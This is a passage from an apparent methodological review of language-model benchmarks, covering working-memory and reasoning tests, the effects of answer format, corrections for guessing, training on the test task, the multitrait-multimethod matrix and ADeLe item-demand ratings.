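Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models automatic notes that listed the opened boxes and where each token had been. If the test measures updating, scores should improve when the notes do the updating. The average improvement was not statistically significant, and they concluded that notes don't solve the models' problem with manipulation. But the top four models already scored 0.87 or above and had little room to improve. The other four all did better with notes, and GLM 4.5V rose from 0.54 to 0.85. With only three runs per model, some of this improvement is probably chance, since unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt. Even so, the overall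 average understates how well the results fit the idea that weaker models fail at updating.

The history changes the card test less. It never includes the current rule, so the player still has to infer the rule from feedback, and people's scores rose by only about 0.06. The history may still change how the player solves the problem. A person relying on memory has to stop using a rule that has just worked five times, whereas a model that can see the history could find the rule by elimination on each turn, which is closer to deduction than to overcoming a habit.

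### Pictures, answer formats and people

The table shows average scores on the spatial test for people and for some of the models, which always had the history.

| | Text, easy | Text, hard | Image, easy | Image, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without history | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| People with history | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
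| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.63 | below 0.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

People's scores did not differ significantly between text and pictures, but most models did far worse with pictures. Six of the ten models scored below 0.05 on the easy image version, although all ten scored at least 0.95 on the same task in text.

Haznitrama and colleagues divide errors into grounding failures, such as misreading a picture or answering in the wrong form, and cognitive failures, which are failures of the ability that the test targets. On the spatial test, naming a box that doesn't exist is a grounding failure, and reopening a box known to be empty is a cognitive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.41 on the easy image version. It averaged about 33 errors per run, and in about 31 of them it named a place where there was no box, so the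 score is a poor measure of its working memory.

The split isn't perfect, because a model that misreads where a box is may also open the same box twice. The answer format also changed with the input, since models answer with a box number in the text version and a pair of coordinates in the image version. Coordinates were not the main problem for GPT-5. Its score on the hard version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added written feedback to the pictures, even though it still had to answer in coordinates. But with the same kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the easy version fell from 0.63 to 0.26, and about two thirds of its guesses named boxes that didn't exist.

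Haznitrama and colleagues conclude from these results that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. That fits o4-mini, whose errors on the hard text version were all cognitive, but not GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which made no errors on that version. Those two had trouble tracking the boxes only from pictures.

People seemed to do better on the picture matrices than on the text ones, the opposite of models. Nine people averaged 0.43 on the text puzzles when choosing among options and 0.44 when writing their own answers, while the average on the picture puzzles was 0.81. But the 0.81 comes from different people, tested by the dataset's creators, and the text and picture puzzles use different rules, so the gap may only mean that the text puzzles are harder. The spatial test is better evidence of an image penalty because its task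 is the same in both versions.

The nine people did about equally well in both answer formats, but the models' ranking changed with the format. Guessing explains part of Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 0.560 with options to 0.385 without them. With eight options, a model that solves a fraction k of the puzzles and guesses at random on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/8 on average. Claude's 0.560 then corresponds to solving about half the puzzles, still well above 0.385. The same correction lowers GPT-5's multiple-choice score from 0.540 to about 0.47, so its rise to 0.605 without options is larger than it first appears. The options must therefore do more than allow lucky guesses. They may have helped Claude eliminate wrong answers and distracted GPT-5.

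The human samples are a weak basis for claims about human-level performance. The 11 people were aged 18 to 29, and most had some familiarity with cognitive tasks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise comparing AI with whichever people are easy to recruit. They propose rating each item by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 scale, an item that 1% of people can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a worldwide sample, so they use a language model to estimate the share from the results of smaller groups. The estimates depend on how well that model predicts the results of people who never took the test.

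Even a small sample can help check whether a test works similarly for people and models, because the same conditions should then be hard for both. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the six spatial and four card-sorting conditions by average score and compared the models' rankings with people's. GPT-5's ranking correlated 0.72 with people's and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.79, about as well as one person's with another's. The other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. The researchers interpret the two high correlations as a sign of "human-like cognitive sensitivity". But the scoring formulas give nearly everyone who is good at both tests close to 1 on the spatial test and about 0.8 on the card test, which could raise the correlations. Across the six spatial conditions alone, GPT-5's scores correlate only about 0.2 with people's.

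### Correlations with outside benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues paired each test with an outside benchmark that should require the same ability. For the spatial test, they used HotPotQA, a set of questions about long passages, modified so that the model receives the text one word per turn and answers at the end. They paired Raven's matrices with ARC-AGI-2, and card sorting with a test of switching between tasks. They also compared the combined NeuroCognition score with an average of 11 general benchmarks.

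| NeuroCognition score | Outside benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory, hard text | Long HotPotQA | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Raven's matrices, images | ARC-AGI-2 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Card sorting, hard text | Task switching | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |
| All three tests | 11 general benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |

The intervals use a standard approximation that treats the models as independent. They should probably be wider, since the ten models include two Geminis, two Groks and two GLMs, and models from the same company share data and methods.

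The result for the spatial test is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Haznitrama and colleagues explain the modest correlation of 0.43 by noting that the spatial test requires the model to search and update on every turn, while HotPotQA requires only one answer at the end. That may be right, but the correlation is too uncertain to need an explanation yet. If the true correlation were near 0.43, a study would need about 22 independent models for its confidence interval to exclude zero.

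The interval for the matrices correlation only just excludes zero, and the result depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and none of the other five models reached 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation from the published scores is about 0.65, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.97. The result justifies repeating the comparison with more models, but it is not yet good evidence that the two tests measure the same ability.

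The combined score gives the firmest result, but it supports only the less interesting claim that generally capable models also do well on these tests. This is unsurprising, because a factor analysis of 156 models in the same paper found that a single factor accounts for most of the differences on standard benchmarks. The researchers say that the individual tests measure distinct abilities beyond this factor. To show that, each test would have to correlate more strongly with its own partner than with the other two, and ten models are far too few to establish such differences.

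### The n-back task

In the n-back task, another test of working memory, participants see one item at a time and judge whether it matches the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters F, K, K, the correct answer for the third letter is "no match" because the letter two steps earlier is F. Psychologists call the second K a lure because someone who compares it with the previous letter will wrongly answer "match".

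Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each n from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. They measured performance by sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The score d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of real matches that the model reports, the false alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n in the n-back task at which d′ drops to about 1. GPT-3.5's capacity was around 3 in most of the letter versions, which they called "strikingly similar" to the human limit.

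The cut-off of 1 was their own choice. A low d′ also doesn't distinguish a model that has lost track of the letters from one that is doing the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the same sequences but had models name the letter they were comparing with the current one. The weakest models, such as Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter in only 9% of 2-back trials because they were doing the 1-back task almost perfectly, naming the previous letter nearly every time. Gemma 2 27B began correctly and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through each sequence. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in the 2-back task and 93% in the 3-back task.

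Whether drifting counts as a failure of working memory depends on the theory. Gong and colleagues favour one in which capacity is mainly the ability to keep attention on a goal despite interference. Under that theory, the test should detect drift like Gemma's. Qwen's errors are not this kind of failure, because it never understood the instructions and so had no correct goal to keep attention on.

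Hu and Lewis also found no sharp limit at 3 for the best model. In the 10-back task, Llama named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% of its match judgements were correct, compared with the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different". When Hu and Lewis first showed it worked examples of every task from 1-back to 10-back, its scores rose to 72% and 85%. Models, even weak ones, also did much better when they could recite the most recent letters before each answer. Hu and Lewis treat that as a different task, because people have no time to recite the letters.

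Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found the same confusion in a spatial version, where models had to remember the position of an X in a grid. They presented identical sequences as text and as images, mainly to Qwen2.5 models. The models scored lower on images and often performed near chance on the 2-back and 3-back tasks. The probabilities the models gave to "match" and "no match" fitted the 1-back task best, regardless of which task they had been instructed to do.

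Liang and colleagues doubt that misreading explains why the vision model did worse with images. When they showed it a single grid and asked for the position of the X, it was right about 80% of the time with images and 54% to 70% of the time with text. This check is weaker than it seems, because a model can tell that two text grids are identical by comparing the characters, without working out the row and column. Poor performance at naming positions would therefore not hurt it much in the text version.

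In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Gong, who also led the ChatGPT study, examined the internal workings of 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Errors were concentrated on lures. On most of the matches that the models missed, the attention heads that carry out the task (components that draw information from earlier text) were attending to the correct item, but competing letters then interfered with the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models fail only because they are doing the 1-back task, since their attention should then have gone to the previous letter. Misunderstood instructions and interference may each explain some of the failures, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt.

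Interference itself may not be a single limit. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, new information disrupts memory for old information, and in the second, old information disrupts memory for new information. Models' resistance to one kind had a correlation of only 0.21 with their resistance to the other, and larger models were better at resisting the first but not the second. A benchmark that reported a single "working memory capacity" would combine these two weakly correlated abilities, and its ranking of models would depend on how many items of each kind it included.

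## Separating the effect of format from the ability

A working memory test with a sensible mix of items may still favour one model because of its answer format. Format can affect a score in at least five ways. A model may guess the right option by luck, or find a clue to it in the wording of the options. The scoring program may misread a correct answer. An output rule, such as a length limit, may cut an answer short. And some models have been trained on far more exam-style questions than others. Test builders can estimate the effect of blind guessing with arithmetic, but they need experiments to estimate the other four.

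### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model takes 200 four-option questions and gets 125 right, or 62.5% (invented numbers). Assume that it knows some of the answers and guesses blindly on the other questions. A blind guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the 75 wrong answers imply about 25 lucky ones. The model therefore knew about 100 answers, or 50%. For a score s on items with m options, the general formula is

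known = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

which here gives (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5.

The formula assumes that a model always picks an answer it knows and otherwise is equally likely to pick any option. Partial knowledge violates the second assumption. A model that knows 40% of the answers, and can rule out two of the four options on every other question, scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, which the correction lowers only to 60%. Tempting wrong options cause the opposite error. If the model knows 40% of the answers and picks a tempting wrong option on every other question, it scores 40%, which the correction lowers to 20%.

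The correction can't change the order of models that have answered the same items, because it applies the same linear formula to every score. It is more useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, and for predicting how much options should raise a score through lucky guesses alone. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without options should score 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% with four options if it guesses on the rest. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) call any excess over this prediction "exploitation", so a score of 78% would mean 8 percentage points of exploitation.

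### Answering without the question

A direct way to look for clues in the answer options is to hide the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) did this with four open models and three benchmarks: MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text; and ARC, which has school science questions and is unrelated to ARC-AGI. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

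The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed each question with four copies of the right answer, or with blank options, so that only a model that remembered the answer's letter could beat chance. The models beat chance only once, and barely. Memorised letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have recognised the text of a correct answer.

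In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. The last column below shows their results after the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
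| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The trained model picked out the right answers more easily in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems, yet the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag itself (87%).

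These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models rely on them when they are also given the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Newer models may also do more than spot the odd one out. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model wrote down a guess at an ARC question, the guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if the model went on to choose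 correctly and 9% of the time if it chose wrongly.

A model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer, although these explanations passed three standard checks. If they are roughly accurate, models answer some items correctly without the question by using knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. A high score when the model sees only the options is therefore a reason to inspect the items, but it is not an estimate of how much the ordinary score is inflated.

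Inspection can lead to a simple repair. In one ARC item, the model must choose which of four objects best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

### Taking the options away

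Benchmark builders can remove both clues and lucky guesses by asking for a free response, but then they have to grade it. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the reference answer and decides whether the response means the same thing. This is usually easier than judging a response without a reference.

The first test of answer matching, in which a language model compares a free response with a reference answer, used hard competition mathematics, where a program can check responses by rule. Scott's π measured agreement with the program, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.72 when it judged responses without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Multiple-choice results for the same questions reached only 0.26, and 85% of the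 disagreements were questions that the tested model got right with options and wrong without them.

The total score can hide this kind of disagreement. When the tested model judged each option separately as true or false, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement between the two methods was only π = 0.43, so they often gave credit for different questions.

For science and general knowledge, Chandak and colleagues found that recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The results show that a multiple-choice score is weak evidence about whether a model can produce the same answers without seeing the options. They don't show that multiple choice is invalid for every purpose, because both comparisons used free responses as the standard.

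Other researchers have measured the gap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *ORQA* (2026) tested models on 480 questions about professional knowledge, with and without their six options. The prediction below is the score a model would get with options if it correctly answered every question it gets right without them and guessed blindly on the rest.

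| | With options | Without options | Predicted with options | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 63% | 3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, best model | 91% | 77% | 83% | 8 points |
| ORQA, frontier models (midpoints) | 79% | 72% | 77% | 2 points |

Blind guessing would account for most of the average gap between formats on both tests. The best GPQA-Diamond score exceeds what guessing predicts by a larger margin, but different models may have been best in the two formats.

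Some of the fall may also come from questions that make little sense without their options. Human graders judged only 126 of the GPQA-Diamond questions specific enough to stand alone and to have a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues found a drop of over 20% even on those, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Across their datasets, the filtering removed more than half the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Converting an old benchmark this way reduces construct-irrelevant variance but may underrepresent other subjects.

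Changing the question format changes how models rank on some tests but not others. The ranking of frontier models stayed the same on ORQA, but several models moved significantly in Chandak and colleagues' comparison. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher with multiple choice, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher. Guessing alone would produce some of the gap between these gains, because a weaker model has more questions left to guess.

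Options can also cause a model to miss a question it would answer correctly without them, which the correction for guessing assumes never happens. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-response formats on matched questions about long recordings. Excluding partly correct free responses, models answered correctly only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

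Benchmark builders who need the convenience of multiple choice can have models reason before showing them the options. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance under this condition. Large models that could see the options while reasoning did substantially better than they did in free text. Delaying the options is less reliable for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again once the options appear. Replacing one option per question, sometimes the correct one, with "No other option is correct" reduced the advantage over free text, but making the wrong options harder did not reliably do so.

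### Reading the answer

Free responses make the score depend more on the program or model that grades them. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large earlier collection of benchmark results. On four benchmarks that required free responses to match a label exactly, the average correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, and the examples probably showed models how to write the label. The figures are rough because only three models appeared in both collections, but Desai and colleagues considered the problem serious enough to exclude the four benchmarks.

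Even careful graders have to choose how to score answers that the grading program can't read. A model that gives 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones scores 60% if the unreadable answers count as wrong and 67% if they are left out. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues give each unreadable answer 0.25, the expected score of a random guess, so this model would score 62.5%. They also tried marking unreadable answers wrong and reached the same conclusions, which is a good check for any benchmark builder to copy.

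Rules about rounding and output length also affect scores. Raman and colleagues round the correct answer to as many significant figures as the model gives. If the answer is two thirds, 0.67 is right but 0.6670 is wrong, which penalises a model for claiming too much precision. In the GPQA-Diamond experiment, some models used up their limit of 2,048 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The researchers reran those questions with higher limits because an empty answer would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

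When a model grades the answers, a test-taker might exploit it by giving several answers or a vague one. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. A benchmark builder can reduce the risk by requiring one final answer and checking a sample of the grades by hand.

### Practice with the format

Even with perfect grading, a model that has trained on thousands of exam-style questions has an advantage over one that has not. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Among models trained with equal computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of word problems.

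The researchers then gave every model the same further training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The differences between newer and older models fell to about half a point on both tests.

They also changed the format of the questions. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The table shows the difference between newer and older models in percentage points.

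| | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models were apparently better at multiple choice without knowing much more. Memorised test questions probably don't explain this, because the difference on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the researchers listed the options. However, cloze is not a neutral standard, because a model scores well by assigning a high probability to the right phrase. In Chandak and colleagues' mathematics test, cloze results showed almost no agreement with the rule-based grades (π of 0.07).

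The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on several hundred thousand mathematics examples teaches a model mathematics as well as the format, so it may have removed a real difference in ability. Checking whether the improvement extends beyond GSM8K, which is Gulliksen's test of coaching, would help to show whether it did.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on each benchmark's own practice data before testing it. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before this training and 88% after it.

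After the training, benchmarks in the same subject agreed much more, which is convergent evidence, but the discriminant evidence improved less. The two mathematics benchmarks had agreed less with each other (0.55) than with tests of common sense (0.64). Afterwards they agreed more with each other (0.84) than with tests of common sense (0.72), as they should, though the 0.84 comes from a single pair of benchmarks. Question-answering benchmarks agreed almost as much with tests of common sense, science and medicine (0.81) as with one another (0.83). Unequal practice had hidden how similar the rankings were, and a general factor may explain why they remained so similar across subjects.

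Zhang and colleagues say that their scores measure a model's potential after adaptation and should complement ordinary testing. These scores suit a firm choosing a model to train further. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score, even if the developer raised it by training the model for the test.

The choice of training data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one small model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on which of four datasets its training samples came from. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. After training on that question, the model is trained on the benchmark's other questions and rewarded when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

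With this preparation, the specially trained reasoning models' average lead of 27 points over their base model almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel attribute much of the lead to familiarity with the task. But their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the reasoning models, so it may also improve reasoning. One group of models, trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Outsiders can apply these methods to closed models only if the companies let them train the models.

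### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Each of these experiments deals with one way that format affects scores. To test for the combined effect, a benchmark builder can measure several abilities, each in the same set of formats, as Campbell and Fiske proposed, and tabulate the correlations between all the scores in what they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists the criteria for reading the matrix. The highest correlation should be between repetitions of the same test. Scores for the same ability in different formats should also correlate well, which is the convergent evidence. They should correlate more strongly than scores for different abilities do, whether those abilities are tested in different formats or in the same one. These two comparisons supply the discriminant evidence, and the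 same-format comparison is harder to pass.

In an invented case, a builder tests reasoning and working memory in multiple choice and free response. Each score has a loading of 0.6 on its ability and 0.6 on its format. Squaring the loadings shows that ability and format each explain 36% of the differences in scores, and the remaining 28% is random error. The abilities correlate 0.5, the formats are uncorrelated with each other, and ability is unrelated to format. The correlations then follow:

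- Same ability, different formats: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Different abilities, same format: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.54
- Different abilities, different formats: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

The full matrix has the expected correlation between two runs of the same test on its diagonal.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Memory, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Memory, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
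| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.72 | | | |
| Memory, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.72 | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | |
| Memory, free response | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

A multiple-choice reasoning score predicts a multiple-choice memory score (0.54) better than it predicts a free-response reasoning score (0.36). The test fails because format affects the scores more than ability does.

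If the builder improves the items until the format loading is only 0.2, the correlation between different abilities in the same format falls to 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. The other two correlations stay the same. The test now passes, since 0.36 is above 0.22.

If the abilities correlate 0.9 instead of 0.5, different abilities in the same format correlate 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.364. This is just above 0.36, so the test fails again, this time because the two abilities barely differ among these models. Format explains only 4% of the differences in scores, so further work on it would achieve little.

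The correlation between different abilities tested in different formats distinguishes the two failures. Subtracting it from the correlation between different abilities tested in the same format gives the effect of format, which is 0.54 − 0.18 = 0.36 in the first case and 0.364 − 0.324 = 0.04 in the last. Dividing it by the correlation for the same ability tested in different formats gives the correlation between the abilities themselves, which is 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5 in the first case and 0.324 / 0.36 = 0.9 in the last. These shortcuts depend on the example's equal loadings and unrelated formats. With real scores, an analyst would have to estimate the loadings.

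A real study would also need many models. Even with 50 independent models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.58, which is far too wide to show that the correlation exceeds 0.22.

### Attempts to apply the matrix to language models

No published study appears to have measured each of several language model abilities in the same set of formats. Haznitrama and colleagues presented text puzzles in two answer formats, but for only one ability. Desai and colleagues came closest by comparing shared concepts and shared scoring formats.

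Their results for bias benchmarks also resemble the invented failure. Several of these benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias, and models' rankings for the two kinds of bias within one benchmark agreed more than their rankings for the same kind of bias in different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, had a correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

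*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to personality, using two questionnaires as the methods. Both questionnaires ask a model to describe itself, so agreement between them could be an effect of self-description. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct, paraphrased and translated prompts as the methods, which would show whether an apparent ability depends on the wording or on English.

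*EviDial* (2026) reports a matrix of nine depression symptoms by five protocols, based on judgements of whether each symptom could be assessed. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. This is the pattern expected if the measurements reflect symptoms more than protocols, though the paper states that these correlations do not independently confirm construct validity. The matrix compares people, not models. Subtracting each participant's average lowered the first correlation to 0.620 and the second to −0.069. A similar adjustment could help in a study of models, because strong models tend to do well on everything.

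### When the format belongs to the ability

A benchmark builder should keep a format requirement that is part of the ability the benchmark claims to measure. If the construct is writing working programs, a missing bracket that stops the program from running is a real failure, and a grader who repairs it before running the code inflates the score. But a rule that the code must appear between specific markers is usually incidental, so the builder can accept code with or without them and still run it exactly as written.

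Answer matching is unsuitable for coding tasks, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Chandak and colleagues suggest running the code instead, and say that translation and summarisation also need other grading methods.

Choosing among options can also be part of the ability, as when a model has to send each customer complaint to one of six departments. The test options should then be the real departments, including any that are easy to confuse. Such uses seem to be a minority. Raman and colleagues cite a study of user-shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice.

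Format can also affect some versions of a model more than others. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models, which have some of their weights removed to make them cheaper to run. In every setting, pruning damaged the models' ability to produce answers more than their ability to recognise them. A developer who plans to use a pruned model for open questions should therefore test it on open questions, even if the original model did equally well in both formats.

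## Checking what each item demands

Changing an item's format tells builders about one of its demands on a model, but the same item may also require specialist knowledge, careful reading and several steps of logic. Builders can check for all of these before testing any model by asking experts or a language model to rate what each item requires, then comparing the ratings with what the benchmark is meant to test. The ratings are a form of content evidence.

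Suppose 40 items are meant to test logical reasoning, but raters judge that 25 of them need undergraduate chemistry and almost no logic. Chemistry is then a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and only 15 items are left to cover reasoning. A Q-matrix could record the skills each item needs with ones and zeros, but it would not show that the 15 remaining items are all too easy to distinguish a good reasoner from an excellent one.

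### Eighteen rubrics and 16,108 items

The most ambitious project to rate items by degree is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one demand from 0 (none) to 5+. Eleven rubrics cover "elemental" abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the applied, natural, formal and social sciences and of everyday facts. The other two cover atypicality and volume, which make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Every level has a description and three example items.

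In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might demand level 4 in modelling minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

They wanted a 4 to mean about the same on every scale. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They applied this rule of thumb to the other scales and left proper calibration to future work.

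The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from AI conferences in 2024. The team started with 21,996 items and removed those that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged to have a wrong answer key, a subjective answer or an ambiguous question. They later removed items on which two grading models disagreed about GPT-4o's answer or were unsure how to grade it. The filter for wrong keys was rough. A person checked 50 of the items it flagged, confirmed the error in 32% and was unsure about 62%. GPT-4o then rated each of the remaining 16,108 items on all 18 scales.

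### Checking the machine's ratings

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items by hand for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. Before the discussion, their agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

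These figures are values of r_WG, an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters chose levels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. But the index is lenient, since two raters who always differ by one level on a six-level scale get 0.83 by the standard formula. GPT-4o could therefore rate every item one level too high and still seem to agree well, even though, under the rule of thumb, one level means a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

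The largest disagreements suggest that some of GPT-4o's ratings are too high. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe cases where GPT-4o rated a demand at least two levels above the human consensus, and report finding none where it was at least two levels below. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it 0. A biased rater would produce such one-sided errors, though Zhou and colleagues treat the absence of cases in the other direction as a sign of quality.

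In the earlier preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the same range and average for agreement with GPT-4o, but in one place they call the figures Spearman correlations. The *Nature* version consistently calls them r_WG scores. A Spearman correlation measures whether two raters put the items in the same order, so it would not change if one rater scored every item higher by the same amount. The preprint also uses "primordial" for the abilities that the *Nature* version calls "elemental".

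Zhou and colleagues also included GPT-4o among the 15 models they tested with these items, so it helped to define the scales on which it was scored. To check whether the results depended on it, they repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose agreement with people averaged 0.83. Predictions of model success based on DeepSeek-V3's ratings were almost exactly as accurate as those based on GPT-4o's. The results therefore probably do not depend on one model's quirks, although the two models' ratings may contain the same errors about what makes a question hard.

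### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

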